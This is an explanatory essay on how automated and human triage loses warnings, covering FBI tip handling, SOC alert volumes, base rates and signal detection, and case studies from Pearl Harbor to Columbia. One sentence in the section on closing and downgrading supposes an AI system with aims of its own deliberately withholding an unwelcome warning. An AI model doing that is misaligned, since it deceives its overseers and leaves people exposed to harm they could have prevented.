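# How automated triage can suppress warnings and alarms in organizations

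## How a warning reaches a decision-maker, and where it can be lost

Large organizations receive more warnings than their staff can read. A warning here is any message, reading or report suggesting that harm may be coming, such as a gas sensor's signal, a nurse's note about a drug reaction, or a stranger's phone call to the police. An alert or alarm is a warning that a machine produces when a reading crosses a threshold or matches a rule. Triage is deciding which warnings a person will see, in what order, and which to close unread. Operators and duty officers once did most of it by hand, but software does a growing share. The software first used fixed rules, then models trained on past decisions, and lately AI agents that investigate warnings and close them themselves.

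Any step in the sorting can lose a warning. Suppression here means any step that keeps a warning from someone who could act on it, whether or not anyone intended that. A supervisor who closes a tip in good faith has still suppressed it.

### The path of one warning

*Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), the FBI deputy director's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, follows one warning almost from start to finish. On 5 January 2018, a close friend of the Cruz family called the FBI's Public Access Line, a call centre in West Virginia that takes public tips for all 56 FBI field offices. She told the operator that Nikolas Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, was mutilating small animals, wanted to kill people and might shoot up a school. Forty days later, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

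The source of the warning was Cruz's own posts and behaviour. Detection happened when a friend noticed them and thought them worth a call. With a machine, detection is a sensor reading or log entry that trips a rule. Taking the call was intake, the point at which a warning becomes an item in an organization's records. During triage, the operator searched the FBI's databases, found an earlier lead that agents had already closed, and consulted her supervisor, and the call centre closed the matter. Had it stayed open, someone would have written it up (summary) and sent the write-up to a field office (escalation), where agents had the authority to investigate. According to NHPR's *FBI Received A Tip Last Month About Florida Shooting Suspect* (2018), the FBI should have treated the call as a potential threat to life under its own protocols and sent it to Miami.

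The earlier lead had got further than the January one. In September 2017 a man in Mississippi reported a comment about becoming a school shooter, posted on his YouTube page under the username "Nikolas Cruz". An agent interviewed him, searched databases and open sources, concluded that nobody could identify the poster, and closed the lead after 16 days. Bowdich gave no reason for the January closure, so we can only guess whether the earlier closure made that decision easier. He also told the senators that nobody will ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

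A warning raised by a machine can also pass through detection, intake and human review, then be lost at escalation. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

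Users' privacy, which the letter cites, is a real consideration against referring an account. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. The company is challenging an order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), and in November it asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits against it (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

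### Why triage cannot be avoided

The call centre receives too many tips to pass them all on. The Public Access Line took about 1.5 million calls and emails in 2017 with a little over 160 staff, and The Washington Times (2024) reported a later volume of 4,300 a day. If the call centre forwarded all of these unsorted, field offices would each receive an average of more than 75 tips a day and would have to set up their own triage desks.

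This pressure is clearer in computer security, where a team called the security operations centre (SOC) watches an organization's computer systems for attacks. Its first-line analysts either close each alert or escalate it for deeper analysis. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. The number of alerts depends on the organization's size and how its detectors are tuned. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand a day and notes that no standard benchmark exists.

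A Ponemon Institute survey, summarized in TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), found an average of 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them. They investigate 37% of the alerts, or roughly 230 per person per day, which allows about two minutes for each over an eight-hour shift. Investigating every alert would allow 47 seconds for each. The exact figures deserve some caution because a company that sells an AI platform for security operations commissioned the survey, but *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) similarly reports that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace and that in many organizations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

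A security operations center (SOC) that receives 10,000 alerts a day can't realistically read them all. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives the typical time per alert as one to five minutes. At that rate, reading every alert would fill between 21 and 104 eight-hour shifts a day. According to Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, the most common size of a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people.

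### Closing, delaying, downgrading, thinning out

Closing a warning is the plainest way to suppress it, as with the Parkland call. A score threshold can suppress many at once. The Department of Justice's 2023 inventory of AI systems describes software that scores incoming FBI tips by how likely they are to be useful leads. The bureau uses the same scores to screen social media posts directed to it, and reviewers never see posts that score below a set threshold. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes a 2019 internal email in which an FBI IT specialist warned colleagues about two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and predicted more such cases once the system went live. FBI officials say that a person still assesses every tip, but that can hardly be true of posts below the threshold.

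Ranking delays low-scoring warnings. According to another version of the Department of Justice inventory, the highest-scoring tips go first in the queue for human review, which is sensible if the scores are good. The delay is only some hours if reviewers clear the queue every day. In most SOCs, if the surveys are right, the queue never empties, so the warnings at the bottom are effectively closed without anyone deciding to close them.

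Downgrading leaves the warning in the system under a milder label. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts labelled low-severity or informational, and nearly 2% on endpoints such as laptops. The company estimates that a typical organization with 450,000 alerts a year leaves about 50 real threats a year uninvestigated. Intezer is a security vendor with an interest in that number, which may not apply to other organizations, but there is little doubt that real threats can be missed this way. OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account was similar, in that reviewers judged what they saw serious enough for a ban but not for a referral to the police.

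Thinning out is harder to spot because the warning still arrives, but without the details that made it alarming. The FBI's software scores phone tips from a synopsis of the call. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reports the bureau's director as saying that AI tools now also transcribe the call, draft the summary and compare the tip with others on file. If a summary of the January 2018 call had read "caller worried about a troubled young man's social media posts", it would have been accurate but would have omitted the rifle and the school. An examiner who saw only that summary would have had no way of knowing that those details were missing.

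A fixed rule can suppress a warning in a case its writer did not anticipate. Tired people can dismiss one because hundreds of false alarms have taught them to expect another, a condition called alert fatigue. Software trained on past judgments can suppress warnings by repeating those judgments, including the mistaken ones. This is a risk with systems such as AACT, which *CORTEX* (2025) describes as imitating analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically. A person, or conceivably an AI system with aims of its own, can also withhold a warning deliberately because it would be unwelcome.

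### Ten thousand alerts, two of them real

Take a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, at the high end of what teams report, and suppose that 2 of them come from real attacks. The base rate, meaning the share of all incoming items that are real problems, is 0.02%. Now put a filter in front of the analysts. It has a sensitivity (or recall) of 90%: it escalates 90% of the real problems. Its specificity is 99%: it closes 99% of the harmless items. On an average day it produces this:

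| | Real attack | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1.8 | about 100 | about 102 |
| Closed | 0.2 | about 9,898 | about 9,898 |
| Total | 2 | 9,998 | 10,000 |

The 100 or so harmless items that reach an analyst are false positives. The 0.2 of a real attack that the filter closes, or one attack every five days, is a false negative. Precision is the share of escalated items that are real problems, here 1.8 out of 102, which is less than 2%. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the general formula is

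precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c)).

The second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because 1% of 9,998 harmless alerts is about 100, while 90% of two real ones is 1.8. An analyst who opens an escalated item will therefore find nothing wrong about 98 times in 100, even though the filter correctly classifies 99% of the harmless alerts.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a very similar case, a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in a thousand would still produce 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Two-thirds would be real only if the false alarm rate fell to one in 100,000. At that rate, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowered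 the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%, so the trustworthiness of an alarm depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm if few were real. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations and other plants, where operators seemed to stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

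Accuracy, the share of all items handled correctly, is close to useless here because a system that closes every alert unread scores 99.98%, higher than the filter in the table, at 99.0%.

### Misses stay out of sight

An analyst has to review the hundred false positives, which takes a whole shift at five minutes each. The analyst usually learns the same day that they were false, and people complain about them. Organizations can also count them. ASIS International's *SOC effectiveness survey*, which covers control rooms for physical security, reports 342 alarms a day, about a third of them false.

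The missed attack is among 9,898 closed items. A reviewer rereading closed alerts at random would have to check nearly 50,000 to expect to find one missed attack, which is why misses are so hard to measure. Axelsson's equations show the same problem. The probability that no alarm means no intrusion stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate, so when there are no alarms, a detector that catches nothing looks about as reassuring as one that catches everything.

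This gives anyone who tunes a filter an incentive to reduce false positives. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of software that detects malicious commands, warns that reducing false positives risks increasing false negatives, and recommends tolerating the false positives and having analysts sift them. That is reasonable as long as the analysts keep believing the alarms, which Axelsson doubted. But the complaints are all about false positives. Suppose a manager raises the threshold so that false positives halve, to 50 a day, and sensitivity drops to 70% as a result. Precision rises to 2.7% and accuracy to 99.5%, and the analysts get back half a shift. Missed attacks rise from 73 a year to 219, but the daily figures don't show this increase.

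Software can have the same bias built in. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before closing, even though nobody may ever check a decision to close.

Organizations usually discover a missed warning through the harm that follows. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports a vendor's survey of 250 security professionals, 60% of whom said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material incident. The FBI found the two tips it had received about Cruz when staff searched its files after the shooting. OpenAI had a system meant to catch banned users who return, but the company discovered Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public.

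## Signals and noise: Pearl Harbor, September 11 and the limits of foresight

The best-known explanation of missed warnings comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack on the American naval base in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of other material that reached the same desks "noise". She wrote that the United States failed to foresee the attack "not for want of the relevant materials, but because of ..." (quoted in Robert Zarate's introduction to Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter's *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

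She also argued that messages later readers took for unmistakable warnings were ambiguous in December 1941, that some even seemed inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii, and that good evidence supported the wrong interpretations. The "war warning" messages that Washington sent to Hawaii on 27 November, for example, mentioned the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Japan attacked the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii, so the officers who expected attacks further west were partly right.

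### Three warnings at Pearl Harbor

In late September 1941, Japan's foreign ministry told its consul general in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers in a secret project called Magic intercepted the request. According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, from a wartime Navy inquiry, naval intelligence sent this kind of material daily to the Chief of Naval Operations and others in the Navy Department, and the President and the State Department also received it.

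Admiral Husband Kimmel led the fleet in Hawaii, and General Walter Short led the Army forces that were supposed to defend it. Kimmel had asked for immediate word of all important developments, and Washington had assured him that he would get it. But according to Dorn's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), a Defense Department review of the government's treatment of the two men, Washington never told them that Japanese agents had orders to report the exact location of ships in Pearl Harbor. Dorn thought that this and other material from Magic, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, might have led them to see Hawaii as a likely target.

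Noise may have played some part in this, because Washington had too few cryptologists and linguists to decode all the Japanese traffic. But they gave priority to diplomatic messages, including this one. The main obstacle was the short distribution list, which left out the people whose ships were in the grid. The list was short for a good reason, since Japan would presumably have changed its codes if it had learned of Magic. The two commanders did not always share information either. When Kimmel learned on 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese aircraft carriers, he did not tell Short.

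The second warning came on the morning of the attack. At about 3:20 a.m. the minesweeper *Condor* alerted the destroyer *Ward* to a periscope near the harbour entrance. The *Ward* searched and found nothing. The crew took it for a false alarm, and the captain, William Outerbridge, went back to sleep. The National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* identifies the periscope as a Japanese midget submarine's. About three hours later a supply ship sighted a submarine trying to follow her into the harbour. The *Ward* sank it, and at 6:53 Outerbridge sent the first of several reports that he had attacked a submarine in the defensive area.

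The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* (2016) traces what happened to his report. The watch officer ashore quickly ordered another destroyer to sea. But the news went up the chain of command one person at a time, slowed by busy telephone lines and repeated requests for the *Ward* to confirm it. The requests were understandable because there had been many false reports before. Kimmel heard at 7:35, 42 minutes after the report, and was on his way to headquarters when the bombing began at 7:55.

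The third warning went to the Army. Two privates at the Opana radar station, on the northern tip of Oahu, began tracking unknown aircraft at about 7:02. They telephoned the Army's information centre and reported the "largest blip they had ever seen", according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*. Most of the centre's staff had just gone to breakfast. The only officer left was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot who had seen the plotting board in use once before.

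Tyler explained his reasoning to the Roberts Commission, the official inquiry into the attack (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). On his way to work in the early morning hours, he had heard a radio station broadcasting, which he took as a sign that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland. The aircraft on the radar were approaching from almost the direction of San Francisco. He thought for a moment, told the operator "Well, don't worry about it", and informed nobody else. No controller was on duty, and he testified that he had very little idea what his duties were.

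Wohlstetter's account fits Tyler's decision well, because Tyler had a plausible innocent explanation for what he heard. It also fits the delay to the *Ward*'s report. Training mattered too, since an experienced controller might have asked how many aircraft the operators thought they were seeing. The Navy had the report of a sunk submarine and the Army had the report of a large flight of unknown aircraft, so nobody considered the two together.

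It is less certain how much the defenders could have done in the half hour after the Opana call. The Army had its fighters on four-hour alert and stored much of its anti-aircraft ammunition away from the guns. Dorn concluded that different choices might not have prevented the attack but could have reduced the losses.

### September 11: noise, rules and neglect

Sixty years later, American officials again had more threat reports than they could use. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, counts more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden in the President's daily intelligence briefs between 20 January and 10 September 2001. Reports that summer pointed to attacks in Saudi Arabia, Israel, Bahrain, Kuwait, Yemen and possibly Rome, but few specified a time, place or method. Some officials wondered whether al-Qaeda was feeding them false threats to study American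 reactions. The FBI's head of counterterrorism later wished he had had 500 analysts reading the material instead of two.

The Commission could not establish whether these dramatic reports concerned the September 11 attacks. Ordinary casework contained more useful clues. On 10 July the FBI's Phoenix office sent headquarters a memo about possible terrorist interest in aviation training in Arizona. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. By late August both matters were with the same section at FBI headquarters, but nobody there seems to have connected them.

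The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* gives one reason warnings were missed before September 11. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had no list of telltale indicators for an attack using aircraft as weapons, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. Without such a list, a memo about flight students did not stand out from other memos, which is close to the problem Wohlstetter described in her study of Pearl Harbor. In the Moussaoui case, the warning also had to meet a legal standard of proof. Minnesota FBI agents wanted to search his belongings, but headquarters staff who had read the warning thought the evidence linking him to a foreign terrorist group was too weak for a warrant.

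The failure to find Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, had more to do with sharing information. In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. In March a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people at the CIA's bin Laden unit opened it, but none acted on it. The officer who had handled the matter had moved on to other work.

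On 11 June 2001, FBI agents investigating the bombing of the American destroyer *Cole* met three analysts in New York: an FBI analyst assigned to the same case, a CIA analyst, and an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit. The analyst assigned to the *Cole* case showed the agents surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why the men in them were being followed and photographed. She had found intercepts linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but a notice on the documents barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. The agents would have recognized the facility from one of their earlier cases.

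The CIA analyst knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight but volunteered nothing. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and entered the country on 4 July.

The FBI analyst on loan to the CIA pieced the story together later that summer, after a colleague asked her to reread the files in her free time. She found the March 2000 cable on 21 August, and three days later both men were on the State Department's watchlist. On 28 August, 14 days before the attacks, her colleague at the FBI sent the New York office a request to look for Mihdhar. The colleague wrote that she wanted the search to start as soon as possible but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

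Rules on sharing explain much of what went wrong in the New York meeting, but not the March 2000 cable, which the people who opened it had every right to use. Their failure to use it was closer to neglect. The two problems need different remedies. Better sorting helps when a warning is lost among others, but not when a rule prevents an agent from seeing it. Removing the rule lets the agent see the warning, but also lets in a great deal of other material that someone must sort.

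A warning could lose details even when it was shared. On 6 August the President received the article "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The version sent to a wider group of officials the next day kept the title but left out the reference to hijackings, the reported surveillance of buildings in New York and the roughly 70 FBI investigations under way.

### Discrimination and the threshold

If officials take more warnings seriously, as people understandably demand after cases like these, they will also act on more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-twentieth-century work on radar, explains why. It treats each item as having some strength of evidence. Real threats tend to have stronger evidence than harmless items, but the two groups overlap. An organization chooses a threshold and acts on everything above it. Wherever it sets the threshold, it will miss some real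 threats or act on some harmless items, and usually both.

The distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It describes discrimination, or how well the evidence separates threats from everything else. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. The hit rate is the sensitivity of the previous section, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that cross the threshold.

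The security filter in the previous section caught 90% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless alerts. Its d′ is 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. Suppose the managers lower the threshold until the filter catches 99% of attacks. This doesn't change d′, so the false alarm rate rises to 10%. Missed attacks fall from about 73 a year to 7, but the analysts face 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. To catch 99% of attacks while keeping the false alarm rate at 1%, the managers would need better evidence to raise d′ to about 4.7.

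American officials lowered their threshold for acting on warnings in the summer of 2001, mainly abroad. The military raised its protection level to the maximum in six countries, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. Officials did far less at home, partly because the only locations specified in the reports were overseas. Greater vigilance there might have helped too. But the agents in the New York meeting were already suspicious, and they lacked the information to identify which man in the photographs mattered. Sharing that information would have improved their ability to tell signals from noise.

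Better evidence often takes time to collect. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies decision analysis to Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must either alert a leader now or wait to learn more. The officers who asked the *Ward* to confirm its report faced the same choice. A confirmed report would have been more convincing, but each request used up some of the hour they had.

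### Hindsight, and whether such failures are inevitable

Anyone who studies these cases already knows how they ended, which makes the signals easier to pick out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in experiments published in 1975. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they rated it as more likely than people who were not told did, even if it had not actually happened. Being told an outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant. When he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

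Investigators can make the same error. They start from the disaster and work back through the files, so a memo about flight students stands out in a way it could not have in July 2001. A fairer test would be to give all of that summer's memos to readers who did not know what happened and see which ones they picked. Hindsight bias does not excuse everything, however. The FBI analyst who found the cable about Hazmi saw its importance immediately, three weeks before the attacks.

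The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous and leaders interpret it based on what they already believe. He also thought that most reforms create new problems. If analysts warn more often, leaders grow used to the warnings and stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon treat the objections as a routine exercise. Betts thought reform could reduce the number of failures, but that governments should also prepare to survive the rest.

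Erik Dahl replied in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that the literature concentrated on failures and neglected attacks that governments had stopped. When he compared the two, he found that broad warnings of danger rarely led to effective action. Governments succeeded when they had specific information about a plot and leaders willing to listen. Six months after Pearl Harbor, for example, American codebreakers worked out that Japan's next target was Midway, and Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, trusted them enough to set an ambush.

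Dahl's argument fits the President's brief of 6 August 2001, which described a danger without saying when or where it would arrive. The National Security Council did not meet to discuss it. Dahl is surely right that studying only failures makes failure look more inevitable than it is. But it is easier to judge afterwards whether a leader was receptive than to ensure in advance that one will be. Specific information also depends partly on someone taking a broad warning seriously enough to look for it. The search of the CIA's files that eventually turned up Hazmi's flight began in May, when an officer worried by the general threat reports wondered where an attack might come.

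### Warnings that were read and discounted

Israel's failure to anticipate the Hamas-led attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, is harder to explain by noise. According to the Israeli army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, its intelligence branch had obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale assault well before the attack. Officers had read the plan and judged it unrealistic. The prevailing belief was that Hamas was deterred, did not want a full-scale war and could not carry out an invasion on that scale.

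The night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed unusual signs in Gaza, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards. The signs reached senior commanders, who discussed them within hours. The commanders settled on less threatening explanations and did not put the border forces on full alert.

Those signs were somewhat ambiguous, as such signs always are. But in signal detection terms, the commanders' belief that an invasion was very unlikely had raised their threshold, so evidence that might have alarmed a newcomer did not alarm them. A better filter would have helped little, because the people with the authority to act already had the warnings.

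## Normalization of deviance: Challenger and Columbia

The Israeli commanders discounted their warnings because of what they believed about Hamas, whereas engineers and managers at NASA twice discounted a warning because they had seen it many times before and every crew had returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. A group normalizes deviance when it comes to accept a departure from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

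Vaughan described a cycle that begins when something happens that the design did not allow for. Engineers take it seriously, analyse it and conclude that the risk is acceptable, usually with a test or calculation to support them. Managers approve the next flight. The anomaly recurs, the crew lands safely, and people come to regard that much damage as normal. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the last flight rather than with the original design. This can happen without anyone being careless, and someone who joins late may never learn that the original standard was no damage.

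### O-ring damage, flight by flight

Workers assembled each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters from segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint") to keep burning gas from escaping. Similar rings sealed the nozzle joint. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

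Engineers had doubts about the joints before the first flight. A test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure when they should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos of protest, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

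Damage then appeared in flight. These are the main cases:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A primary field-joint ring had lost 0.053 inches to hot gas | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Marshall's problem log: "not a constraint to future launches" |
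| STS 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas had passed primary rings, and a backup ring showed heat damage | Thiokol: "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| STS 51-B, April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights running |
| STS 61-A, October 1985 | Hot gas had passed two field-joint rings | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |

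The decision after 41-B set the pattern. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had held pressure in the laboratory. That margin of about 5% made erosion an accepted condition instead of a fault. By mid-1985 a newer model had lowered the predicted maximum to 0.070 inches. Then the 51-B ring turned out to have lost more than twice that. At the top-level review before the next flight, the briefers discussed the damage but did not mention that it had exceeded the prediction.

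They blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air into a joint to see whether it sealed. The air blew holes through the putty that shielded the rubber rings, and the holes later focused hot gas on the rings. After technicians doubled the pressure for nozzle joints, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56%. The proposed fix for the problem on 51-B was to double the pressure again, because a weaker check could miss a ring that was not sealing. The share then rose to 88%.

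Managers also kept citing the backup ring as a reason to accept erosion of the primary ring, although NASA had formally stopped relying on the backup in December 1982.

A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until someone resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed the one on the O-rings and waived it himself each time. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems in the tracking system, though nobody had fixed them. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall had wanted old items off the list. Its staff logged Thiokol's request on 18 December and marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy testified that the closure was a clerical error and that it kept the constraint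 from coming up at the flight readiness review. The top-level review took place on 15 January, before the problem was marked closed, so only the December entry could have kept the constraint out of that review.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch, 51-C, had flown with O-rings at 53°F (12°C) and had produced the worst leak of hot gas past a field joint. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called his engineers together that afternoon, and by evening they were on a call with Marshall and the launch site in Florida. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from testimony.

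Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold rubber would be slower to fill the gap as the joint opened. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Marshall's George Hardy replied that he was appalled but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones, and that the new rule might force NASA to wait until April.

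Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his vote. In Florida, meanwhile, Thiokol's Allan McDonald was still arguing for a delay. When the company came back on the line and recommended launching, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

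Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, its managers did not notice that they were instead trying to prove the motor would fail, which they could not do.

Thiokol's objections did not reach the people who could have stopped the launch. A Marshall deputy had advised telling Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, but Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office, decided against it. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the issue belonged at his own level and had already been resolved. Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and the associate administrator for space flight all told the Commission that they had not known of the objections. Aldrich and the associate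 administrator also did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers.

Headquarters had some warning in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every case of erosion. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but it ended with the advice that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol's analysis after the cold launch of 51-C named low temperature as a cause, but by the time it reached the top-level review, it had been cut from 18 pages to a single chart that omitted temperature. Erosion also never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to Aldrich, because the booster project did not classify it as an anomaly.

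### The flights missing from the comparison

Boisjoly was right about the cold, but he could not quantify its effect. Someone on the call objected that flight 61-A had also leaked hot gas, at 75°F. This objection is fair if one considers only the flights with damage, since they were spread fairly evenly between 53 and 75°F.

The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights in its analysis. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damage to field-joint rings, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above (3 of 19 excluding a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them). If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. This figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the Commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. Still, NASA had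 the information in its files and could have plotted it in minutes.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did the fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature,

where p is the probability of damage and the data determine a and b. An undamaged flight counts in this model as much as a damaged one. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. Then they estimated how likely damage was to become a catastrophic failure of a field joint: at least 13% at 31°F, the joint temperature at launch, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

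The 13% figure should be treated with caution because it extends the trend to 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. NASA disliked such estimates anyway. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." But if the figure is roughly right, *Challenger* would probably have survived the launch that morning, and the engineers' objection would have counted as another false alarm.

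### Columbia: foam as a maintenance problem

In the *Columbia* accident, seventeen years later, the anomaly was a foam strike. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke from the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The shuttle's original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could harm the orbiter, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam loss on more than 80% of the flights with usable photographs. Crews kept landing safely, technicians replaced the dented tiles, and managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck *Columbia*. Earlier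 losses from that spot had counted as in-flight anomalies, which had to be resolved before the next launch. This time managers assigned a study with a later deadline and kept flying. Their justification rested largely on the fact that foam had not yet destroyed a shuttle. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team during *Columbia*'s flight, reread it while the shuttle was in orbit and called it "lousy".

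Engineers assessing the strike wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. They and others made three requests, none of which produced pictures. Ham cancelled one after she asked who needed the images and found nobody who would state a mandatory requirement. The engineers could hardly show that the pictures were essential without first seeing the damage. Thiokol's engineers had been in much the same position in 1986, when they had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

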